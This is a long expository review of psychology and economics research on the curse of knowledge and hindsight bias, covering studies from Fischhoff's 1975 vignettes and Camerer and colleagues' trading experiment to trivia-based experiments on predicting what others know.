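# The Curse of Knowledge and the Novice's View: How Expertise Biases Analysis and What Newcomers Add

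## What the curse of knowledge is, and three claims that are often confused

The curse of knowledge is a bias in estimating what a less informed person knows or thinks. People tend to skew these estimates towards their own knowledge. For example, a teacher expects the class to follow a step that only the teacher finds obvious, or a programmer writes a help page that makes sense only to programmers. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s and economists since the 1980s. It is now commonly used to explain bad manuals, bad lectures and, more doubtfully, the failures of expert analysis.

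Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners explain how to wire an electronic circuit to novices, people with little or no knowledge of the domain. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners did, and fewer concrete ones. In an invented example, an expert might say "route the signal through the amplifier", while a beginner might say "push the red wire into the hole next to the battery". Someone who doesn't know what an amplifier is could follow only the second instruction.

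The curse is one explanation for this, in which the experts overestimated what the novices knew. Larrick and Feiler (2015) offer another in *Expertise in Decision Making*: as a skill becomes automatic, experts lose awareness of its separate steps, so they may be unable to list them even if they judge accurately what the novice lacks. To detect the curse itself, a researcher has to ask experts to estimate what other people know and compare the estimates with what those people actually know.

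### From hindsight bias to the curse of knowledge

That kind of measurement began with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events. One described a British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Some students got only the account, while others also got a sentence presenting one of the endings as the true one. For three of every four groups that got this sentence, it was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending from the information in the passage.

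In one run, students who had not read how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurka victory, the averages were 21.3% among students who had read no ending and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff used four events in six runs, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78, while students who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

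A student could defend the higher probability because news that the British won is some evidence of how strong they were. Fischhoff granted that this might be sound reasoning for recurring events. His two follow-up experiments weaken this defence. In one, he asked 80 students who had read an ending to answer as they would have without it, and reading the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the other, he asked 94 students to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Their own views of the war were irrelevant because they only had to estimate what others thought. The ending still shifted their guesses by 8.7 points, which is the curse of knowledge, though Fischhoff did not call it that.

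The replication record for these vignettes is mixed. The paper's entry in FORRT's open-science atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring a known ending with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The effect across all their comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. The evidence for hindsight bias in general does not come only from these vignettes. A 2012 review, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, counts more than 800 papers that feature it. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), researchers have found it in many experimental and real-world settings, and warning people about it has no discernible effect.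 Still, the failed replications are a reason to distrust any single figure for the size of the bias.

The name came later. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) applied the idea from psychology in a trading experiment and credited the term, in a footnote, to Robin Hogarth, a researcher on judgement. The paper describes people who predict others' judgements as "unable to ignore the additional information they possess".

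Some writers use "hindsight bias" and "the curse of knowledge" interchangeably. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) applies both terms to an 11-year-old who cannot understand why his 6-year-old sister believes in Santa Claus. It is clearer to keep "hindsight bias" for knowledge of how things turned out, and "the curse of knowledge" for any knowledge that distorts a judgement about a less-informed person. The paper does separate the curse from plain egocentrism, which would lead people to project their ignorance onto others as readily as their knowledge. In the experiment it describes, children aged three to five who knew what was inside a toy overestimated what a puppet knew about it, but children who did not know did not tend to overestimate the puppet's ignorance.

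### Three claims under one label

In popular use the phrase has spread to something else. Ryan, in *The Curse of Knowledge*, an article for the retail trade, takes it to mean that people become less open to new ideas as their expertise grows, and mentions the 1989 paper as a source of the phrase. The 1989 experiment tested whether people who knew some companies' actual earnings could guess what less-informed people had forecast. Openness to new ideas did not come into it. At least three claims now travel under the label:

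- Experts misjudge what other people know.
- Experts' frames limit what they find in the evidence. A frame is the set of expectations and categories through which a person selects and reads evidence.
- People without the frame contribute something useful.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. A structural engineer may badly overestimate how much her clients understand about loads, but her calculations can still be right and her clients' opinions about loads can still be worthless. A doctor who settles on a familiar diagnosis and overlooks a rare one may know exactly how little medicine his patients know. His mistake also gives no reason to think that a passer-by would have caught the rare disease, since the passer-by may never have heard of it. And people without the frame can help even where experts have no blind spot. Larrick and Feiler explain that averaging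 many people's estimates works because errors on the high side cancel errors on the low side. For averaging to help, the newcomer's errors need only differ from the expert's.

Popular arguments are weakest when they move from "experts miss things" to "novices see them". Larrick and Feiler give the example of a baseball fan who follows every turn of a game but pays no attention to the uniforms or the food stands. They write that the fan would be no better than a novice on those points if asked to help with a marketing campaign. This doesn't show that the fan would be worse than a novice.

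In one study, knowing less was an advantage. Wood and Lynch found in 2002 that consumers with high prior knowledge learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers with little, apparently because they assumed they already knew it all and so were less attentive. But when a cue marked the information as new, the knowledgeable consumers learned more than the others.

### Novices, outsiders and fresh examiners

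People who praise "fresh eyes" may mean different kinds of people. A novice knows little or nothing about the domain. An outsider is skilled in another field but new to this one. A fresh examiner has not seen the earlier conclusions or the background of the case, but is often as expert as the person who has.

The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000), a survey of research on learning, describes a 1991 study by Wineburg that shows how far an outsider differs from a novice. Wineburg gave historians and high-achieving secondary-school students a test of facts about the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other periods or regions knew only a third of the answers, and several students outscored several historians. Both groups then worked through historical documents. The historians were far better at posing alternative explanations and checking one source against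 another. The medievalists and Asia specialists had this advantage as much as the Americanists did, because they could apply the historian's method outside their own fields.

The later study, from 1998, followed two historians and a group of trainee teachers as they read documents on Abraham Lincoln and slavery. One historian was a Lincoln specialist. The other, who was not, at first explained the contradictions in the documents much as the trainees did, by invoking modern ideas like speech writers and spin doctors. The trainees stopped there, but this historian suspected that the problem was his own ignorance of the nineteenth century, kept reading, and by the end had reached the interpretation the specialist started with. One historian is weak evidence, and he matched the specialist without surpassing him. But he progressed very differently from the trainees, and a researcher who had grouped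 them all as "non-experts" would have missed this.

The word "novice" also adds to the confusion. The National Research Council reports that some groups who design teaching materials pair each subject expert with an "accomplished novice", whose job is to keep challenging the expert until the expert's ideas for teaching make sense. These novices are outsiders because their expertise is in another area.

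Discussions of fresh examiners come mostly from forensic science. Thompson, in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, recommends that a case manager handle the background of a case so that the scientist who interprets the physical evidence can work without it. This arrangement keeps the scientist's training and removes only the expectations that the background would create. If blind examination prevents errors, that supports controlling what experts hear and when they hear it, but not the idea that untrained people would do the job well. Much of the evidence that people cite for novices concerns blinded experts or outsiders instead.

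### Calibration and resolution

The claim that "experts misjudge" is still too vague, because a judge can be wrong in two ways. Calibration is how closely average estimates match actual rates. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen, the forecaster's calibration is perfect. Resolution is how well a judge tells cases apart. Suppose it rains on ten of twenty days. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on ten days, nine of which are rainy, and 10% on the other ten, one of which is rainy. Both have perfect calibration, but only the second has any resolution, so only her forecasts help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

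The same distinction applies to guesses about what other people know. Suppose two teachers, Anna and Ben, predict what percentage of a class will answer each of four questions correctly.

| Question | Actual share correct | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 65% | 50% |

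Anna overestimates her class by 15 points on every question, as the curse of knowledge predicts, but she knows exactly which questions are hard. Ben's average is correct, but he can't tell which questions are harder than others. Anna's estimates are therefore much more useful for deciding what to explain again tomorrow. A researcher who reported only that she overestimates her class would miss this.

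Knowing a subject well does not guarantee good calibration about one's own answers either. Larrick and Feiler describe a comparison of information technology specialists and undergraduates on questions about technology. Both groups gave estimates, along with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The specialists' estimates were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, so, like the undergraduates' ranges, they contained the right answer less than half the time.

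### What experts reliably do better

Knowledge is not a handicap overall. An expert is someone whose training or experience in a domain makes them reliably better at its usual tasks, and experts in this sense have large advantages. In a chess study that the National Research Council describes, a master, a good club player and a novice each saw a mid-game position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On the first attempt, the master placed 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the novice 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three placed two or three correctly. The master's advantage came from recognising patterns that occur in real games.

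Experts also sort problems by what matters for solving them. Physicists group textbook problems by principle, such as conservation of energy, while novices group them by appearance, such as whether the picture includes an inclined plane.

More surprisingly, given the folklore about naive questions, experts can be better than novices at noticing that a question makes no sense. Researchers gave experts and students this puzzle: a board is in two pieces, one piece is two-thirds as long as the whole, and the other is four feet longer than that piece. The puzzle is impossible because the other piece can only be a third of the board. The experts quickly saw this. Some students did too, but others set up the equation and got a board length of minus twelve feet. In another study, more than three-quarters of the children tried to work out a ship captain's age from the number of sheep and goats on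 board.

These advantages carry over poorly to other domains, and Larrick and Feiler argue that they develop only where the task is predictable and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters work under such conditions, and in one study that Larrick and Feiler describe, it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. Clinical psychologists and political pundits mostly do not work under such conditions, and their predictions are only marginally better than those of novices. A credential is therefore not enough to make someone an expert in the sense that matters here, and when a novice matches a pundit, it may be because nobody does the task well.

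### Which studies bear on which claim

To test whether experts misjudge what others know, a researcher must compare what the experts think novices know or can do with what the novices actually know or do. Market games, laboratory guessing tasks and studies of professionals who predict beginners' performance all allow this comparison.

None of those can show that a frame hides evidence. To show that, a researcher has to vary the frame and see what experts find. Chess studies do this with problems that have both a familiar solution and a better one, and forensic and medical studies do it by giving only some examiners a prior expectation. Projects in which many teams analyse the same data come close, since they show how much conclusions depend on the analyst, but often nobody knows the right answer.

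The claim that people without the frame are useful needs a direct test of what they add, through scored forecasts, open contests, or grant reviews that assign evaluators at random. The test should compare an analysis that includes the newcomer's judgement with the same analysis without it. A novice who is less accurate than every expert on a panel might still improve the panel's average. Another might spot a real flaw that all the experts missed, but still do harm by raising twenty false alarms.

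## The formal definition and the market experiment that tested it

To measure the curse of knowledge, a researcher needs a standard for what an unbiased person would guess. Camerer and colleagues took theirs from a rule of probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. Suppose Alice knows everything Bob knows about a company, plus one extra fact. Bob's best forecast of the company's earnings depends only on what he knows, so Alice can work it out by setting her extra fact aside. The fact may change her own forecast, but it should not change her estimate of Bob's.

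Economic theories of unequal information usually assume that people can do this. In such a theory, a seller who knows a car's hidden faults predicts exactly what a buyer who can't see them will pay. Camerer and colleagues proposed instead that the informed person's estimate falls somewhere between the two forecasts:

estimate of the uninformed forecast = w × informed forecast + (1 − w) × uninformed forecast

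The number w is the strength of the curse. At w = 0, Alice obeys the law. At w = 1, she acts as if Bob knew everything she knows.

In an invented example, Bob expects a company to earn $3.00 a share, while Alice has seen the accounts and knows that the true figure is $4.00. When asked what Bob expects, she says $3.40. She has moved 40 cents along the $1.00 between his forecast and hers, so w = 0.4. If Bob had expected $5.00, she would have said $4.60 with the same w. The curse can therefore push an estimate up or down, toward what the informed person knows. The measure also becomes unreliable when the two forecasts nearly agree. If Bob had expected $3.98 and Alice had guessed $4.02, w would be 2, although her guess was only four cents off.

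### Trading on other people's forecasts

Economists had reasons to doubt that this bias would matter outside a psychology laboratory. Participants in the earlier studies had no money at stake and never learned how accurate they were. They also made their judgements alone, while in a market people with better judgement might correct everyone else's prices. Camerer and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether incentives, feedback and trading would each reduce the bias.

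In the first stage, 51 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, read reports on eight real but little-known companies. Each report contained a decade of earnings and an investment analyst's outlook for 1980. The students predicted each company's 1980 earnings per share and received a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure.

Two months later, other Wharton students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded an asset that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average prediction. The actual earnings had no effect on the asset's value, so a sensible trader would have ignored them. Each of the two markets had nine traders who had taken part in earlier market experiments. Each company had two trading periods of a few minutes. Traders could sell assets they did not own, so anyone who thought the price was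 too high could profit by selling. Before, between and after the trading periods, traders estimated the first group's average and earned 25 cents for each estimate within 10% of it.

The report on Diamond Shamrock, an energy and chemicals company, shows how the curse might arise. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report said that buying a coal producer had cost about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost less the next year. Someone who knows that earnings then rose by about 30 cents may see this as an obvious clue and assume that the first group used it. A reader who doesn't know sees it as one remark among many, alongside others about oil reserves, plastics and the recession.

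For comparison, Camerer and colleagues gave the same estimating task to MBA students at the University of Chicago, who knew the actual earnings but did not trade. Nineteen of them were offered a dollar for each estimate within 10%. Thirteen had the same offer and also learned the right answer after each company. Another 31 Chicago students guessed the first group's average without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses scattered randomly around it. This is good evidence that knowing the actual earnings caused the bias, since students who didn't know them could do the task.

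### What incentives, feedback and markets did

The Chicago students who knew the earnings were biased towards them even though they were paid for accuracy. Those who received feedback did no better overall than those who did not. With only 13 people and eight companies, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from feedback.

Trading reduced the bias more. The traders' final estimates showed about half as much bias as the Chicago students' estimates. The reduction was statistically significant for three of the eight companies, while for two others the traders were slightly more biased than the students. Prices were also partly biased. They settled between the first group's average prediction and the actual earnings, and statistical tests ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Camerer and colleagues could measure the bias in prices in 13 comparisons. In 11 of them, it was smaller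 in the second trading period than in the first, but only four of those 11 differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

"Half" is also a rough figure because the traders differed from the Chicago students in more than their access to a market. They attended the same school as the people whose forecasts they were estimating, had experience with similar experiments, and estimated each average three times. Any of these differences might have helped them.

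Economists often argue that markets correct mistakes because people who make them go broke. Nobody was likely to go broke in these short sessions, so Camerer and colleagues checked whether less biased traders were more active. They ranked each market's nine traders from −4 (most biased) to +4 (least biased) by their first estimates. Leaving aside the median trader, those on the less biased side made 55.8% of the bids, offers and acceptances, compared with the roughly 50% expected if bias had no effect on activity. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small.

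For this mechanism to work, less biased traders must also have some idea that they are less biased. After the experiment, the traders guessed how they ranked on earnings from their estimates, and their guesses correlated with their true ranks at 0.58 in one market and 0.78 in the other. By then they had seen the first group's average for every company, so they may have remembered how well they did. Camerer and colleagues treated these correlations as upper bounds. Accurate estimators also did not reliably make more money from trading. The correlation between accuracy and trading profit was 0.39 in one market and −0.03 in the other. The paper concludes that the market corrects errors through the activity of its more rational traders. That explanation is plausible, but an excess of six percentage points is weak evidence that it accounts for a halving of the bias.

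*Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) has since tested the general idea in a much larger study. Its 2,153 online participants answered 15 reasoning problems, then chose how much to bet on their answers, how much to bid for a bonus that depended on them, or how many votes to cast for them in a committee. On average, people with correct answers bet, bid and voted more, so the group results were better than the individual ones. But the improvement varied greatly by problem. Group results were much better than individual ones for mistakes about compound growth, barely better when people ignored base rates, and worse for the winner's curse, in which bidders overpay because they forget what winning reveals about an item's value.

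Much of the variation depended on whether people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 across the problems and strongly predicted how much the group results improved. The curse of knowledge was not among the 15 problems, but by the same reasoning, a market should correct it only if people who suffer from it are less confident in their estimates than people who do not. The 1989 experiment is too small to settle whether they are.

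### How the bias can reduce losses from unequal information

The curse costs the person who has it, but it can help the market as a whole. Suppose, again with invented figures, that buyers can't see inside used cars and will pay $6,000 for any car that looks sound. One car has a hidden fault and would be worth $2,000 to a buyer who knew. An unbiased seller asks $6,000. A seller with w = 0.4 imagines that buyers partly see the fault, so she estimates that they would pay $4,400 and asks for that. She loses $1,600, and the buyer overpays by $2,400 instead of $4,000. In the standard theory, fear of bad cars makes buyers offer less for every car, and owners of good cars then refuse to sell. Buyers have less to fear if sellers lower their prices for hidden faults.

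The benefit is not guaranteed. With the same w, the seller of a car worth $8,000 would ask $6,800, and buyers willing to pay $6,000 would walk away. Camerer and colleagues expected a similar pattern in businesses where experts price goods for a less-informed public, such as investment banks that sell new shares, with good products costing too much and poor ones too little. They argued only that the bias may improve welfare, and they did not test this. They cited bargaining experiments in which only one person knew how much money there was to divide. That person offered more when the sum was larger, although making the same offer every time would have earned them more. The curse could explain this, but so could a sense of fairness.

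Later economists have built the bias into formal models. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) models evaluators who exaggerate what an expert could have known in advance and so underrate the expert. *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2026) uses w itself in a finance model. A company founder can pay to produce a report for an investor, and w is the probability the founder wrongly assigns to the investor already knowing what the founder knows.

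If the founder's private knowledge determines the project's return, the curse makes her report less, because she thinks the investor may have already heard the good news. She pays for a report only when the return exceeds the cost divided by (1 − w). With a cost of 0.3 in the model's units, an unbiased founder reports when the return is above 0.3, but a founder with w = 0.4 reports only when it is above 0.5.

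The effect reverses if her knowledge only helps the investor interpret the report. Suppose early sales depend on both the founder's skill and market demand, while the project's return depends only on demand. A founder with little skill may hide weak sales because the investor would blame them on weak demand. If she thinks the investor already knows about her skill, she worries less and reports more. The investor gains by making better decisions, while the founder loses because she pays for more reports. The firm's total value can be highest at a moderate w. Banerjee and colleagues derived these results mathematically, without data on real founders.

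### Paying for information that hurts

The traders in the 1989 experiment had no choice about seeing the actual earnings. If people knew that such information would mislead them, they could decline it when given the choice. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) tested whether they would.

In their first experiment, students predicted how long another student would take to solve a puzzle. Predictors earned a cent for each second they predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. Solvers spent 422 seconds on average, including the majority who gave no solution within the ten-minute limit. Predictors who had not seen the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who had seen it guessed 216. The informed predictors earned $1.46 on average and the uninformed ones $1.77.

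Another 53 students chose which kind of predictor to "hire", with their own pay matching that predictor's, and 33 of them (62%) chose an informed one. On average, the students expected informed predictors to earn 65 cents more than uninformed ones, but the informed predictors earned less. The 62% is only marginally different from an even split, so the mistaken expectation is the stronger result.

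The second experiment tested whether people would give up money for information that made their estimates worse. Sixty-six students watched clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, such as a scene with and without a helicopter's shadow, and estimated how many uninformed classmates would spot the difference. The correct figure was 20%. Students who had not been told the difference estimated 30% on average, and students who had been told estimated 58%. For one clip, each student could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope that revealed the difference. Nineteen of the 66 (29%) opened it, and none of them earned anything from their estimates. Those who left it closed earned $1.49 on average.

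Some of the 19 may have been curious, or may have taken the price as a sign that the information was useful. Most students declined it, and only about 5% opened the envelope when the choice came in the first clip.

People can partly learn to avoid the mistake. In a third experiment, 59 students chose six times between the results of informed and uninformed guessers from the second experiment, with a ten-cent fee for choosing the informed ones. The share who paid the fee peaked at 37% in the second round and fell to 19% in the last, after the students had seen over several rounds how few people had really spotted the difference. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a small pilot in which Camerer auctioned the earnings information from the 1989 experiment to 18 people. Most offered money for it at first, but after four rounds very few did, and some wanted payment to take it. The lesson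 may be harder to learn outside these experiments. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, found that people who judged others' work did not avoid information about luck, even though it biased their judgements and they could have done without it.

### From students to professionals

Investment bankers might be less biased than these students, since they have years of practice and far more money at stake. Camerer and colleagues replied that large incentives and long training had not improved learning much in other laboratory studies. They added that a simple task with quick, clear answers may be easier to learn from than a noisy real market. This is a reasonable argument for expecting the bias in professionals, but it does not show how large their w would be.

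The experiment also did not involve expertise. The "informed" traders were students who had seen one extra number. This makes the cause of the bias easy to identify, but an underwriter who has priced shares for twenty years differs from her customers in many other ways. For example, she may have learned how they react, even if she can't imagine knowing less than she does.

The effect also depends on the task. Loewenstein and colleagues warned against generalising far beyond problems whose answers look obvious in hindsight. Being told the answer to a trivia question often improves people's predictions of how many others will know it, because a surprising answer suggests that few will. Some earnings reports may look more obvious in hindsight than others, and eight companies are too few to represent the forecasts that professionals work with.

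Studies of professionals have found mixed results. *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* tested 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that those with more hindsight bias performed worse. However, it measured how well the bankers remembered their own earlier ignorance, not how well they judged what clients knew. Banerjee and colleagues cite studies that found the curse in doctors, judges and auditors, and others in which it survived experience, feedback and direct warnings. By contrast, *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* (Reeve, Holmes and colleagues, 2001) reports a field experiment in the Sydney office of a large accounting firm, where auditors evaluated a company's internal controls. Auditors with relevant experience were less affected by knowing the outcome. Experience with a task may therefore shrink the bias without removing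 it, and a w measured in students could be too high for professionals doing their usual work.

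## Laboratory experiments on guessing what other people know

The most widely retold demonstration of the curse of knowledge is a 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student in psychology at Stanford. Newton had some people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs while others tried to name them, and asked the tappers to predict how often the listeners would succeed. The study is an unpublished dissertation, so most people who cite it rely on popular accounts.

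These accounts agree on the main result but differ on the details. According to *Music Monday Can You Name That Tune Most Likely Not* (2019), a teacher's blog post, the songs came from a list of 25, and listeners named the song in 3 of 120 attempts, or 2.5%. *Tappers and Listeners*, from The Pastor's Workshop, reprints an account by the business writers Chip and Dan Heath with the same figures. The two texts share a sentence almost word for word, so they count as one source. Gizmodo describes about fifty students who each tapped a song of their own choice and expected their partners to succeed about half the time. Fifty students with one song each could not have produced 120 attempts, so at least one account gives a simplified version of the design.

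The main finding still holds, because even with only three successes, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%, far below the half that tappers predicted. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads while listeners hear only knocking. The gap alone does not prove this, because the tappers may simply have been optimistic or may not have realised how little a rhythm reveals. To show that knowing the tune caused the error, a researcher would need predictions from people who heard the same taps without knowing the tune.

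### The violin task

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, adapted a story that psychologists use to test whether young children understand that people can hold false beliefs. A girl, Vicki, puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Readers then estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each of the four containers. The best guess is the blue one, where she last saw the violin.

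Three groups read versions of the story that differed in one sentence. Denise moved the violin to the red container in one version, to a purple container in another, and to "another container" in the third. Readers who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34% on average, compared with 23% among readers who didn't know where it was. They also gave the blue container a lower average, 59% instead of 71%. Readers who knew that the violin was in the purple container showed no significant bias towards purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge distorts their judgements about another person's beliefs when that person might plausibly act in line with the knowledge. Vicki might go to the red container out of habit, because it stands in the old place, but she has no reason to try the purple one, which stands somewhere else.

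Psychologists often compare effects across studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. The standard deviation here was about 23.5 points, so the 11-point effect of knowing the location gives d = 0.47. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader who knew the location gave the red container a higher rating than about 68% of readers who didn't, compared with 50% if knowing had no effect. Readers who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one 19% on average, so the effect of plausibility was 15 points, or d = 0.65.

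Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning*, wanted to use the task to measure how well individual adults take another person's perspective. In their first experiment, readers gave the red container an average of 23% whether or not they knew that the violin was in it. They then ran six more experiments, and across all seven, with 3,074 participants in total, the effect of knowing was only d = 0.20 and the effect of plausibility d = 0.24. At d = 0.20, the average reader who knew the location rated the red container higher than about 58% of readers who didn't.

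The original study had about 50 people in each group. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.20 only about 17% of the time, and usually only if its sample happened to exaggerate the effect. There was already reason to doubt the original effect in adults because, as Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt note, it was almost as large as the effects in similar tasks with three- and four-year-olds (0.59 and 0.55).

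The small effect that remains is unlikely to be chance. In the largest experiment, which had about 300 people per group and varied the order of the containers, readers who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average of 22%, while readers who didn't know where it was gave it 17%. But knowledge may not be the whole cause. In another experiment, readers who knew the violin was in the purple container gave the red one 31%, and readers whose story never mentioned moving the violin gave it 29%, compared with 22% among readers who didn't know the location. Neither of the first two groups had any reason to believe the violin was in the red container. In the combined data, knowing that the violin was in the red container also did not significantly lower the ratings of the blue one.

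Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that effects this small may matter little in everyday life. That is reasonable for situations like Vicki's, in which the reader knows exactly what she saw and can work out what she believes. It is less convincing when people have to estimate how difficult something is for others, as teachers do. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment with nearly identical pictures, knowing the difference almost doubled people's estimates of how many others would spot it.

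### Learning forty trivia answers

Trivia questions are closer to the teacher's problem, and researchers can find out exactly how many people know each answer. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, used 40 questions that 100 students had already answered without studying them. On average, 44% of these students got a question right, and the figure ranged from 2% to 89% across questions.

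In the first experiment, another 131 students went through all 40 questions three times. For each question they typed an answer, saw the correct one and estimated what percentage of other participants would know it without studying. Tullis and Feder measured resolution as the correlation between a student's estimates and the actual percentages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean no relationship.

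| Average across students | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Seconds needed per question | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Estimate of others' success | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Overestimation, in points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Resolution | .55 | .51 | .49 |

As the students learned, they overestimated others' knowledge more and became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones (resolution). Both changes are statistically clear but small, with d = 0.28 for overestimation and 0.34 for resolution. Most of the overestimation was already there in the first round, when the students answered 43% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the same as the people whose knowledge they were estimating. Yet after seeing each answer for a few moments, they thought that 53% of others would know it.

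Repetition alone could have caused these changes, so in the second experiment 131 students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. On the questions without answers, their own scores stayed at 37% or 38%, and their estimates of others were about right on average in every round. On the questions with answers, they overestimated others by about 6 points in the first round and 10 in the third, according to Tullis and Feder's fitted trend line. So learning the answers, rather than seeing the questions repeatedly, inflated the estimates.

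Resolution, in contrast, fell over the three rounds whether or not the students saw the answers, though the evidence for this is weak. Tullis and Feder calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change. Both were slightly below 1, so the data hardly favour either. The evidence is much clearer that seeing the answers improved resolution, which in the first round was about .55 for questions with answers and .44 for questions without them. An obscure answer is a clue that few people will know it. Students who had seen the answers were therefore worse at estimating how much others knew overall, but better at picking out the questions that others would find hard.

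In the third experiment, students no longer had to answer a question before making an estimate. They saw either the question with its answer or the question alone. Based on the fitted lines, they overestimated by about 10 points with the answer and 3 without it. But neither overestimation nor resolution got reliably worse over the three rounds, even though the students learned the answers they saw, getting 76% of those questions right on a final test, compared with 33% of the others.

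The fourth experiment tested this difference with 352 students. Each student studied ten of the answers once, ten twice, ten three times and ten not at all, and then estimated how many others would know each one. Half of the students answered each question just before estimating, and half made all their estimates first. Both groups overestimated how many others would know the answer far more on questions they had studied three times than on questions they had never studied. The effect was slightly larger for students who answered first (d = 1.13) than for those who estimated first (d = 0.94). Answering first therefore tied the students' estimates more closely to their own knowledge, but resolution, or how well they told easy questions from hard ones, was nearly identical in the two groups (.48 and .47).

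### Three explanations

Psychologists have three main explanations for these errors. One is that people fail to set aside what they know. They start from their own point of view and adjust it for the other person, but they stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. If this is right, any knowledge should distort estimates. People should also give their own experience too much weight, and do so more as they learn.

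Another explanation is fluency, meaning how easily an answer comes to mind or is processed. People may notice that an answer feels easy and conclude that it is easy for everyone. If so, knowledge that feels strange should cause little bias, and a feeling of ease should cause bias even in people who don't know the answer.

The remaining explanation is that learning destroys useful cues. What people find hard is usually a good guide to what others will find hard. Suppose a student needs nine seconds to remember the capital of Australia and one second to remember the capital of France. She can infer from the difference that fewer people know Australia's. After studying both, she answers each in a second, and the cue is gone. She will then be worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, even if she gives her own experience the weight it now deserves. Trying to ignore that experience won't help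 unless she has better evidence.

### Testing the explanations with the trivia data

Tullis and Feder tested the first and last of these ideas by measuring whether a student had answered a question correctly and how long the answer had taken. They calculated how well these two cues predicted other people's success and how strongly they predicted the student's estimates of that success. If people can't set aside their knowledge, they should rely on the cues more than the cues' accuracy justifies, and this overreliance should grow with learning.

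In the first experiment, the gap between the value of the cues and students' reliance on them narrowed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, the fitted value of the cues fell from about .48 in the first round to .29 in the third, while students' reliance on them fell from about .57 to .30. The students relied on themselves too much at first, but by the third round they did so about as much as they should. Their estimates still got worse because they had nothing better to use. They also became less consistent in how they weighed the two cues.

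This is good evidence that lost cues explain at least part of the fall in resolution. Tullis and Feder also argue that learners do not rely too heavily on their own experience, but their fourth experiment supports this less well than they suggest. Reliance was .55 for students who answered first and .48 for those who estimated first, but the cues were worth only about .35 in both groups. Both groups therefore relied on their own experience far more than was justified. Delaying the answers removed only a little over a third of the excess, so a larger reduction might still have improved resolution.

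These experiments also don't show why people, on average, overestimate how much others know. Tullis and Feder acknowledge that their data can't separate the competing explanations of that error. The loss of cues explains why a student would confuse easy questions with hard ones, but not why her estimates would go up instead of down. A failure to set knowledge aside or a misleading feeling of ease is a more plausible explanation for the increase.

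### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

Studies of children offer a better test of the fluency explanation. Ghrear, Fung and colleagues (2020), in *Only Familiar Information is a "Curse"*, taught children aged four to seven either familiar or unfamiliar answers to the same factual questions, then asked how many of their peers would know those answers. Across three experiments with 309 children, only those who learned familiar answers showed the curse of knowledge.

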